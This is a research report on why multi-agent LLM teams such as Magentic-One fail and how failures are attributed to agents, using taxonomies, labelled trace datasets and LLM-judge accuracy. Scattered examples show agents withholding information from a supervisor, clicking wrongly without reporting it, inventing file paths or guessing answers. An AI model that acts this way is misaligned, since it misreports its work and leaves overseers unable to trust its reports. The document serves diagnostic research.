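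Cemri and colleagues describe an exchange of this kind in a team that operates simulated phone apps. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask for clarification either. A message from either agent could have fixed the login, but neither sent one, and the task ended unfinished.

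### The calendar with no year filter

In the Who&When run where the team switched from scrolling to using a calendar, it was looking for a web page from 2015. At steps 53 to 55, in the second trial, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to select the year, but the calendar had no year filter. WebSurfer clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting that the filter was missing.

There is a good case for blaming the Orchestrator, because it chose the calendar strategy and gave an instruction that no agent could have carried out. WebSurfer normally sends a screenshot with each report, so the Orchestrator may have been able to see that the calendar offered no choice of year. The report also names the element WebSurfer clicked, so the Orchestrator could have noticed the wrong click.

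The case against WebSurfer is about as strong as the case against the Orchestrator. WebSurfer's prompt lists the page's interactive elements, so it had better information than the Orchestrator about what it could click. It could also have replied that there was no such control instead of clicking. The bad instruction did no harm until WebSurfer acted on it, and WebSurfer then reported the wrong click in the usual form.

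Ma and colleagues conclude that it would be inappropriate to blame either agent alone. This is reasonable, because the Orchestrator could have given a valid instruction, which might have led WebSurfer to the right date, and WebSurfer could have reported the missing control, so that the Orchestrator could try another route. Under a rule that assigns blame to the earliest correctable step, the Orchestrator would be at fault simply because it acted first.

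Sharing the blame also suggests a repair that a developer might miss under the other two verdicts. WebSurfer's standard report lists what it clicked but not whether it fulfilled the instruction. A developer could add a required line for this and tell the Orchestrator to change its approach whenever the answer is no, though WebSurfer's model might still fill in the line wrongly.

However, the exchange may not have determined the run's outcome. The human annotators blamed WebSurfer for an earlier mistake at step 32, when it did not scroll straight to the bottom of a page as instructed. After the calendar failed, the team made two more plans, and a content filter stopped the last one at step 92. The misunderstanding helps explain why the second trial got stuck, but the team still had other ways to find the page.

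Ma and colleagues found similar ambiguity in four other GAIA runs. In three, the Orchestrator told FileSurfer to open a PDF when it was unclear whether the team had downloaded it. In one of these, FileSurfer made up a file path and tried it. In the other two, the result was "File not found", so the Orchestrator could at least see what was wrong. The case against FileSurfer is much weaker in those two runs, and the fault probably lies between the Orchestrator and WebSurfer, which was supposed to have downloaded the file. In the fourth run, the text recognised from an image was incomplete. The Orchestrator did not check it before telling WebSurfer to proceed, and WebSurfer guessed the answer.

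### How often does communication fail?

Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) gives the best-known estimate. To build it, experts read 150 traces from five frameworks and named the problems they saw, without using a fixed list. They compared and merged these names into 14 failure modes. Annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

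On 15 traces, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels two annotators agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94% of the labels. This agreement is high, but the sample was small and the annotators had worked on the definitions together.

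The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. OpenAI's o1, given examples, had earlier agreed with the human labels 94% of the time (kappa 0.77). The table shows each mode's share of all labelled failures, not of runs, because one run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
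| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment, 32.3% | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
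| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification, 23.5% | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Some papers quote different shares for the three categories. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier version of MAST.

The 32.3% includes failures that are not due to poor communication. The largest mode in that category is acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent can do without any teammates. The three modes that most clearly concern an exchange between agents are failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they account for just under 10% of failures.

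That figure is probably too low, because an annotator can recognise withheld information only if the trace shows what the agent knew. Other failure modes can also involve exchanges between agents. In Magentic-One, repeated steps often involve both the Orchestrator and WebSurfer, but MAST classifies repetition as a design problem. The calendar exchange could count as a failure to ask for clarification, a departure from the task, or both.

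The shares also depend on which teams are studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from one another. It finds that several MAST modes, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, require a shared process and so do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Cemri and colleagues include 195 Magentic-One traces in their data but show that team's failure profile only in a chart, without exact figures. The shares pooled across all teams are a poor substitute because some of those teams write software or solve mathematics problems.

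A common failure mode does not necessarily cause runs to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs by newer models and finds that incorrect verification shows the largest difference in frequency between the two. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed traces but also in 50% of successful ones.

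Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the teams they had studied. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, they rewrote the role instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion. The team then solved 11 of 32 programming tasks instead of 8, a smaller gain than from the review loop. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the better of the two changes raised ChatDev's score from 89.6% to 91.5%. Clearer instructions also raised the AG2 team's score on mathematics problems from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4. Even after these changes, ChatDev still failed most of the 32 harder tasks.

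### How an error spreads through the team

In the swimming pool run, WebSurfer's misreading went straight into the final answer. In a longer task, it could have affected other agents' work first. Suppose the user had also asked for bus routes to the pools. The Orchestrator might record Castle and Station as verified in the task ledger, tell WebSurfer to find the buses and ask the Coder to work out the journey times. Both agents could do this perfectly and still produce a useless answer. The Coder would receive the names of the pools but not the timetable, so it couldn't notice the mistake.

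Re-planning can make such an error harder to find, because it removes WebSurfer's reading of the timetable but keeps the false ledger entry. Someone who reads only the later part of the trace will then see agents relying on that entry, with no sign of where it came from. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a chain of errors can hide its origin in this way.

Agents may also treat weak evidence as stronger each time they pass it on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that work in sequence to estimate a probability. In one case, the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the team settled on a confident estimate.

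*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error as an infection. Let s(t) list each agent's chance of holding the error after round t. The matrix A records which agents send messages to which others, β is the strength with which the error passes along a connection, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. I is the identity matrix, which stands for each agent's link to its own previous state. While the error is still rare,

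s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

The error spreads if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how well connected the team is. For an orchestrator with two-way links to four specialists that aren't linked to each other, ρ(A) is 2. If β is 0.3, then βρ(A) is 0.6, so the error spreads when δ is 0.5 but dies out if better checking raises δ to 0.7.

Errors reached most agents quickly in centrally run teams and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. For the central teams, the best-fitting value of δ, the rate at which agents in the model drop errors, was zero. The curves fit the data almost perfectly, but many models can fit a line that rises and levels off, so the close fit is only weak evidence that errors spread like infections.

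A hub can also stop errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n specialists that work on separate parts of a task, each with a chance p of making an error. The hub catches a share d of the errors, and one uncaught error is enough to spoil the answer. If the team corrects every error the hub catches, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If four specialists each have a 10% chance of error and the hub catches none of the errors, the team fails 34% of the time. If the hub catches three-quarters of them, the team fails just under 10% of the time, about as often as one specialist working on one part of the task.

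The two models are compatible, because a hub stops the errors it catches and passes on the rest. The result therefore depends mainly on how well the hub checks. Magentic-One's Orchestrator may catch fewer errors than the second model suggests, because that model's formula ignores the chance that the Orchestrator makes the same mistakes as the specialists. The formula also leaves out the Orchestrator's own errors, which can reach every specialist and which no other agent is assigned to catch.

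### Centralised teams compared with other arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, the kind of comparison that Magentic-One's designers had left to future research. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the work and combined the results, while in the decentralised teams the agents debated with one another.

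| Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | no figure |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before combining their findings. The Minecraft tasks instead depended on a short sequence of actions. A single agent could craft a wall in three turns, while a centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. The messages for these assignments used up the budget without adding information.

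The web research result is the most relevant to Magentic-One, and there the orchestrator made almost no difference. Across all the tasks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took nearly four times as many turns. The comparison does not directly test Magentic-One, because these teams worked in parallel, while Magentic-One's specialists work one at a time and each has its own tools.

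The orchestrator seemed to keep information from getting lost. Kim and colleagues measured context omissions, where an agent fails to use something the team has already established, at 8.3% in centralised teams and 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where specialists answered to an orchestrator but also exchanged messages directly.

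In the study's best-known result, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, measured from the text in the traces, not how much more often the teams failed than a single agent. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* presents the larger figures alongside its own theorem, but the theorem limits the increase in failures to a factor equal to the number of agents. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so the 17.2 figure cannot be the increase that the theorem limits.

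The error amplification figures of 4.4 and 17.2 are also weak evidence that orchestrators improve results by containing errors. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance (p = 0.658). They also used the same amplification figure for an arrangement on every benchmark, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the arrangement's other features.

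In all three model families, centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models did better on the web research tasks with strong specialists and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. This suggests that even a good orchestrator has trouble making up for poor reports from its specialists.

### When each agent does its own job correctly

Both agents made a mistake in the calendar exchange, but a team can also fail when no agent makes one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that interactions between controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. Checking each agent separately would miss such a fault.

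Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a post from September 2025, gives the example of a developer adding a specialist for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to Magentic-One. The Orchestrator can then do a GitHub task through WebSurfer, commands in the ComputerTerminal, or the new specialist. If WebSurfer switches to a different branch, or version, of the project in the browser, the ComputerTerminal stays on the old one and could run tests correctly on the wrong version. WebSurfer's report of the switch and the ComputerTerminal's report of the test results would both be true, but the Orchestrator might conclude that the new version had passed.

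Microsoft uses the term tool-space interference for cases in which tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make a team less effective when combined. Here the developer created the problem by adding a third route to the same project, though one could blame the Orchestrator for not keeping track of the two versions. The trace would list only the agents.

Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* why the original team is less exposed to this. Its designers controlled every part, so if the Orchestrator chose the wrong specialist for a task, they could add examples to its instructions or change the specialist's tools. Developers lose some of that control when they add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools from many suppliers. Each supplier's program, called an MCP server, offers the same tools to every agent and has no information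 about the rest of the team.

Microsoft examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Unflagged errors were a more serious problem. MCP has a flag that marks a reply as an error, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 replies without the flag as describing errors. One search tool returned only "error: job". An agent that receives such a reply may treat it as a normal result and pass it on, much as the Orchestrator can accept a mistaken report from WebSurfer.

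The survey measures how common these hazards are but does not measure how often they make a team fail. Some of the unmarked errors may have occurred only because the researchers did not have the logins that many servers require. The GitHub example is hypothetical.

Extra tools can make an agent worse even if it never calls them, because their descriptions take up space in the model's context. Microsoft (2026) estimates that a server with eight tools might add 2,000 tokens (units of text), so five such servers would add 10,000. A developer whose agent gets worse after adding tools has to find out whether the context is too crowded or the tools conflict. One test would be to replace a suspect tool's description with unrelated text of the same length. If performance recovers, the description's content was the problem rather than its length.

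## Which agent is blamed most often, and why do the counts disagree?

In two of the main collections of failed Magentic-One runs, human annotators blamed WebSurfer more often than any other agent. In a separate study of four orchestrated teams, annotators blamed the orchestrator for about two-thirds of failures. Which source a developer relied on would therefore determine whether they worked on the browser or on planning.

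### How the Who&When labels came about

The 184 failed runs in Who&When come from two systems. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of them, none longer than ten steps. Magentic-One produced the other 58 (30 on GAIA questions and 28 on AssistantBench questions). The Magentic-One logs have 5 to 130 steps, and Zhang and colleagues left out the rest of GAIA because such long logs are hard to annotate.

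Three experts in AI agents labelled the runs, spending 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work. They went through three rounds:

1. Each expert read a third of the logs. For each log they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted whether they had any doubt.
2. The three discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed, instead of settling them by majority.
3. Each expert checked another's labels, and the group discussed any problems and re-labelled where necessary.

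Only one person read each log in the first round, so a confident mistake could survive unless someone noticed it in the third.

Under their guideline, the experts had to blame one agent for every run, preferring an agent that made a mistake over one that only took redundant steps. This probably lowers the Orchestrator's share of the blame. If the Orchestrator repeats a useless instruction ten times after WebSurfer has clicked the wrong link, an annotator can treat the repetition as redundant and the click as the mistake.

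WebSurfer is blamed most often in the researchers' chart of the 58 Magentic-One runs. The chart also includes the Orchestrator, FileSurfer and the Assistant, but not the ComputerTerminal.

### A similar result from fuller traces

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues ran three systems themselves, 380 runs in total, and kept the 220 that failed. Magentic-One failed 91 of its 149 runs, Captain-Agent failed 85, and SWE-Agent failed 44. Because SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, the annotators blamed its failures on a function, such as planning or editing code, rather than on an agent.

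A program placed between the agents and their language model recorded every request and reply, so the annotators could see what each agent had received. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that these are not enough to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of its runs.

In the fuller traces, agents that act on an external environment, such as a website or a code base, caused about half or more of the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%, depending on the system. Chen and colleagues found a closely matching pattern when they plotted the Who&When labels in the same way. They suggest that agents that deal with websites, files and online services have more opportunities to fail because these are unpredictable.

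The 91 Magentic-One failures are not independent, because the researchers ran each task several times. One difficult website could account for several of WebSurfer's failures.

### The study that blames orchestrators

Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the entropy equation, first counted failures in four teams. One used Magentic-One's specialists. The others wrote research reports, operated a web browser, or retrieved documents to answer questions. Annotators classified each failure as either an orchestrator failure, meaning an error in planning or in choosing a specialist, or a specialist failure, meaning an error in using a tool.

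Orchestrators were responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, and specialists for the other 32.3% (the paper's introduction gives 32.4%). The orchestrator's share was highest in the document-retrieval team, at 79.0%, and lowest in the browser team, at 63.8%. If 67.7% is a simple average of the four teams, the other two must each be about 64%. One of those two has Magentic-One's specialists, so its orchestrator's share was more than twice the highest that Chen and colleagues found for any orchestrator or planner.

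Zhu and colleagues document their count less fully than the other two groups. The appendix describing it doesn't report the number of failed runs or any measure of agreement between annotators. Still, the gap is too wide to be chance unless the sample was very small. Even with only 50 failures, a share of 64% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Testing the explanations

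Different definitions of responsibility do not explain the gap by themselves. Chen and colleagues' rule about missed checks should give TraceElephant a high share of orchestrator failures, because the Orchestrator often had the means to catch a specialist's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* re-examined 29 Magentic-One runs from Who&When and found that 90% contained contradicting evidence that the team did not use. Yet TraceElephant's share of orchestrator failures is low.

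One possible reason is that the annotators applied the rule narrowly. It covers agents that are "explicitly responsible" for checking, and Magentic-One has no dedicated verifier. A broader reading would put nearly all the blame on whichever agent checks last. *WebSight* (2025), which describes a web agent with a verification component, similarly reasons that if the system produced an incorrect result, the verifier must have failed, because it did not catch the error.

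Differences between models do not explain much of the disagreement either. Who&When's runs used GPT-4o, as did the orchestrator in all four of Zhu and colleagues' teams. The specialists in those teams used GPT-4o or the older GPT-4. Weaker specialists should have made more mistakes, which would lower the orchestrator's share of the blame.

The tasks only partly overlap. Zhu and colleagues used GAIA and AssistantBench, but also tests of short programs, questions about images and research reports. This could explain some of the gap. But the orchestrator's share was nearly the same in three very different teams, including the one that browsed the web, so the kind of task probably isn't the main cause.

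The categories better explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues divide errors into planning errors and tool errors, so a loop naturally counts as a planning error. They describe orchestrators that lost track of the task and then repeated themselves or stopped too early. An annotator following the Who&When guideline would instead look for a specific mistake, often an earlier one by a specialist. For example, in the DVD run, the annotators blamed WebSurfer for opening the wrong calculator at step 8, but someone using Zhu and colleagues' categories could reasonably blame the Orchestrator for continuing for more than 60 further steps without finding a price.

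Zhu and colleagues explain their own result similarly. An orchestrator can often work around a specialist's error by changing the plan, but this gives it more to keep track of. If it then fails, the failure appears to be the orchestrator's, even though a specialist made the first error.

Blame also depends on how the designers divided the work between agents. *WebSight* attributes five failures to the planning agent, seven to the reasoning agent, which proposes the next action, and three to the action agent, which finds the right place on the screen and clicks. In Magentic-One, WebSurfer both chooses the element and clicks it. Browsing accounts for ten of the 15 failures if the reasoning agent's work counts as browsing, while planning accounts for 12 if that work counts as planning. The sample is very small, but a larger one would have the same problem.

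Finally, none of the three main counts has a category for failures that no agent caused. Barke and colleagues do have such categories, and used them to sort the critical failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When:

| Cause of the critical failure | Runs, of 44 |
|---|---|
| Misreading a tool's or another agent's output | 15 |
| A block by a safety filter or a website's access rules | 9 |
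| Not following the plan or an instruction | 8 |
| Inventing or altering information | 4 |
| Misunderstanding the user's goal | 4 |
| A task that needed a tool the team lacked | 3 |
| A connection or system fault | 1 |

Blocks, missing tools and system faults account for 13 of the 44 runs, or 30%. Who&When still attributes the failure in each of those runs to one agent.

### Blame per run and blame per step

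An agent that acts more often has more chances to cause a failure. The following invented figures describe 100 failed runs, each with one responsible agent.

| Agent | Steps taken | Failures blamed on it | Failures per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| WebSurfer | 1,500 | 45 | 3.0 |
| FileSurfer | 100 | 5 | 5.0 |

The Orchestrator has the most failures per run and the fewest per step, while FileSurfer has the fewest per run and the most per step. A developer who wants to prevent as many failures as possible should look first at the Orchestrator. But a call to FileSurfer is twice as likely to cause a failure as an Orchestrator step, which matters if the developer plans to give the team many more file tasks.

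In the real system, the Orchestrator acts between the specialists' turns, so it normally takes more steps than any one of them. WebSurfer is still blamed more often in Who&When, so the number of steps can't explain its lead over the Orchestrator. It could help explain WebSurfer's lead over FileSurfer, because most of the tasks involve far more browsing than file handling.

An agent's failure rate per step also depends on how the software logs steps. Who&When splits the Orchestrator's choice of the next agent into several steps, while TraceElephant counts it differently. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's step counts looked much higher in Who&When, although runs in the two collections averaged almost the same number of model calls (28.8 and 29.3). The extra steps would make the Orchestrator's failure rate per step look lower without any change in its behaviour.

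*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports something close to an error rate per step for three systems that write research reports. It gives the share of each agent's outputs that contained a mistake in content or citation. For orchestrators, this ranged from 16.8% to 92.5%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of the summaries that a searcher wrote from several documents at once contained mistakes, while agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes. These rates include errors that were not decisive, so an agent could have a high rate and seldom ruin a report. The wide range among orchestrators suggests that a single figure for the role would not be very useful.

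Counting every mistake in a run gives a different result again. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of the runs had at least two. In the run where the Orchestrator kept returning to the idea of sending an email, they marked 22 failures. The first ten were WebSurfer's, mostly for not finding information about the right date, and the next eight were the Orchestrator's. A labeling method that allows only one agent per run would attribute all of these failures to one of the two agents.

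### How reliable are the labels?

Each Who&When annotator was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The annotators resolved these doubts by discussion, but their agreement does not show that another group would choose the same labels.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so the annotators disagreed about the agent 28% as often as chance would predict, and about the step 36% as often. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper also describes the annotators dividing the traces among themselves in that round.

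Barke and colleagues report a higher kappa, 0.89, for their failure categories. But their 30 test runs came from three systems, one of which has a median run length of only three steps.

Ma and colleagues reviewed the Who&When labels independently for 29 of the Magentic-One runs on GAIA, leaving out a thirtieth because its question was ambiguous. They considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

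- In nine runs, the team made several attempts with different strategies, and each could have its own decisive error.
- In five runs, the fault lay in the coordination between agents, as with the calendar that had no year filter.
- In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen.

The calendar run shows the problem with several attempts. The team had to find an entry from August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures, and it went through four trials:

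| Trial | Steps | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–38 | Scroll through the archive | WebSurfer did not go straight to the bottom as instructed |
| 2 | 39–65 | Use a calendar | The team got stuck in the calendar |
| 3 | 66–87 | Scroll again | The team did not find the entry, but thought of using the pattern in the pages' addresses |
| 4 | 88–92 | Use the address pattern | A content filter blocked the language model |

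WebSurfer made the labelled mistake at step 32, during the first trial. The fourth strategy might still have worked if the filter had not stopped the run.

A content filter blocked a model call in 12 of the 29 runs, according to Ma and colleagues' notes. In five of the 12, the blocked call is the labelled step. Ma and colleagues accept those five labels as correct, and the block did end the run, but a developer would learn little from the name of the agent whose turn it was. Three other runs reached the limit on rounds. In one, the team had found the right item and only needed to examine a photograph, but the labelled step was step 24, where the reviewers saw no obvious error.

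Errors in the labels may not be random, in which case they would not roughly cancel out in the overall count. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) argues that Who&When labels usually mark the earliest detectable problem rather than the most important one. In its example, the annotators blamed WebSurfer at step 4 for returning a page of search results without extracting anything from it. WebSurfer later clicked the same page repeatedly despite better instructions, and then a content filter ended the run while the Orchestrator was updating its ledger. Ma and colleagues' notes fit this argument, since six of the seven labels where they found no clear error are at step 8 or earlier. If annotators tend to choose the first unhelpful page, WebSurfer will get too much of the blame.

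Three groups of researchers reached different verdicts on one run, in which the team needed a PDF of a research paper from July 2020. The Who&When annotators blamed WebSurfer at step 3 because it could not reliably reach the document. Barke and colleagues blamed FileSurfer at step 33 for trying to open a file path that did not exist. They chose the later step because the Orchestrator had recovered from the earlier trouble by switching specialists. Ma and colleagues describe what appears to be the same run and find the responsibility ambiguous, because the Orchestrator had told FileSurfer to open a paper that no agent had downloaded. The two later reviews also disagree about whether the paper was downloaded, because Barke and colleagues believe the download succeeded.

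In and colleagues would keep all three verdicts. They note that researchers already treat disagreement about whether a post is hateful as useful information, and they extend this approach to technical failures. A count of blame would then report a range for each agent instead of one figure.

Creating failures deliberately also avoids doubtful labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs by Liu and colleagues. For each one, they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the responsible agent and step are known. But the set can't be used to find which agent fails most often in practice, because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

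### What the counts mean for newer teams

The clearest counts come from old models. Who&When used GPT-4o, as did Zhu and colleagues' study, which also ran some specialist agents on GPT-4. Chen and colleagues name GPT-4o as their default judge model but do not say which model ran the agents in TraceElephant.

A better model can change which agent is blamed most, even if every agent improves. Suppose a team fails 100 tasks: 50 because of WebSurfer, 25 because of the Orchestrator and 25 because of other agents. A new model prevents 80% of WebSurfer's failures and 40% of the rest. WebSurfer now causes 10 failures, the Orchestrator 15 and the other agents 15. The Orchestrator has overtaken WebSurfer, and its share has risen from 25% to 37.5% of the 40 remaining failures.

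In practice, the change would be less simple, because preventing one error can expose another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 26 of 95 runs from several systems. If a new model had prevented only WebSurfer's mistake in such a run, the team might still have failed, and a different agent would have been blamed.

Many teams also give different models to different roles. In two of the three systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, the agents closest to the sources ran on much weaker models than the orchestrator and invented information more often. The paper suggests the weaker models, rather than the roles, may explain this. A developer who pairs a strong orchestrator with a small browsing model could therefore find that WebSurfer is again blamed most often, even in 2026.

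## How accurately can a language model name the responsible agent and step?

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using a language model instead. The model reads the trace and names one agent and one step, and researchers check its answers against human labels. On Magentic-One runs in 2025, GPT-4o matched the agent label about 55% of the time and the step label less than 9% of the time. Later methods match the agent in up to about 75% of runs, but most still miss the step in at least 70%.

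### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole trace and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the first step and says whether it contains an error that could hinder the task. If not, it reads the first two steps and judges the second, and so on. The search ends at the first "yes".
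- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the trace contains the most critical mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The last two methods can make an early error that they cannot correct. In the swimming pool run, which has mistakes at steps 1, 9 and 10, a binary search first picks either steps 1–5 or steps 6–10 and never returns to the other half. A step-by-step judge that wrongly flags a harmless search at step 3 stops there and does not reach the misread timetable at step 9.

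The methods also differ in cost. Let C be the number of tokens in the question and instructions, T the average number of tokens in a step, and n the number of steps. Ignoring the judge's short answers, the costs are

all at once: C + nT

step by step, stopping at step k: kC + T × k(k + 1)/2

binary search: mC + nT(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(m−1)), where m is log₂ n rounded up

The table applies these formulas to a 50-step trace. The last column assumes 500 tokens of instructions and 320 tokens per step, which is roughly the size of a real Magentic-One log.

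| Method | Calls to the judge | Cost | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | C + 50T | 16,500 |
| Binary search | 6 | 6C + 98.4T | 34,500 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 20 | 20 | 20C + 210T | 77,200 |
| Step by step, reading to the end | 50 | 50C + 1,275T | 433,000 |

The step-by-step method uses many tokens because each call repeats all the earlier steps. On the real logs, Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 17,106 tokens for all at once, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for step by step. Reading to the end would take far more than 87,720 tokens, so the judge must usually have flagged a step in the first half of the trace.

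### GPT-4o's scores in 2025

The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When. The first figure in each cell is for a judge that also received the task's correct answer, and the second is for one that did not.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% / 12.0% | 4.2% / 4.2% |
| All at once | 55.2% / 53.4% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
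| Step by step | 34.5% / 32.8% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
| Binary search | 51.7% / 36.2% | 6.9% / 6.9% |

The step scores correspond to only a few runs. The all-at-once method found the right step in two or three runs, about as often as random choice would, and the step-by-step method found it in four or five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step method locates errors better because language models have trouble finding details in a long text. They saw the same ranking with other models, but a lead of one to three runs is weak evidence for that explanation.

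An answer that is a few steps off could still help a developer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled step, the all-at-once method scored 43.1%, higher than the other two methods. But that window covers about a fifth of a 50-step trace, so a random guess would also be accepted fairly often.

The random baseline for agents looks too low. No run has more than five agents, so picking one at random should be right at least 20% of the time. A better baseline would be to always answer "WebSurfer" without reading the trace, which would be right as often as WebSurfer is the labelled agent. WebSurfer is the most blamed of four agents, so that must be at least 15 of the 58 runs, or 26%. The share is probably closer to half, given how often Chen and colleagues found agents that deal with websites at fault.

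If WebSurfer has half the labels, always naming WebSurfer would be right in 29 runs, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's best method. The step-by-step method would do worse than always naming WebSurfer. GPT-4o's 55% is therefore much weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than it seems when compared with 12%.

Zhang and colleagues also added up the verdicts over all 58 runs. Every method correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent most often at fault, but this too is a weak test, because a program that always answered "WebSurfer" would do the same. Two of the three methods also got the top two agents right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can rely on such totals more than on the verdict for a single run. Totals can be accurate even when individual verdicts are not, because errors can cancel out. If a judge wrongly blames WebSurfer in five runs and wrongly clears it in five others, the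 judge's total for WebSurfer is still correct.

All three methods did worse on longer traces. Zhang and colleagues divided the traces into five groups by length, the shortest with 5 to 17 steps and the longest with 93 to 130. In the longest group, step accuracy was close to zero for every method. Part of this decline would happen with any judge, because longer traces have more steps to choose from, but agent accuracy fell too.

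Early reasoning models also rarely named the right step. OpenAI's o1 raised step accuracy to 10.3% with the all-at-once method and 13.8% with the step-by-step method, but its agent accuracy with all-at-once was only 41.4%. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o on steps with both methods.

### Numbering the steps

Many of GPT-4o's wrong answers were counting errors. The original all-at-once prompt gave the judge a long conversation without step numbers and asked for the number of the faulty step. When Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment, the judge named a step beyond the end of the log in 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs.

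They changed the prompt by numbering every step and adding the guidelines that the human annotators had followed. The judge received the correct answer in every case.

| Prompt and model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, GPT-4o | 55.2% | 6.0% |
| With step numbers, GPT-4o | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| With step numbers and guidelines, GPT-4o | 59.2% | 23.6% |
| With step numbers and guidelines, GPT-5 | 59.2% | 23.6% |

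The numbers account for most of the improvement. The guidelines added three more points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The chat version of GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on average.

Once the steps were numbered, the all-at-once method found the right one about three times as often as the step-by-step method had, which undermines the earlier ranking of the three methods. Only the all-at-once method had required the judge to count steps, because ordinary software tracks the position in step-by-step and binary search. Zhang and colleagues had tried a remedy that used more tokens, about 149,000 per run. The all-at-once method chose the agent, and the step-by-step method then examined only that agent's turns, which raised step accuracy to 12.3%.

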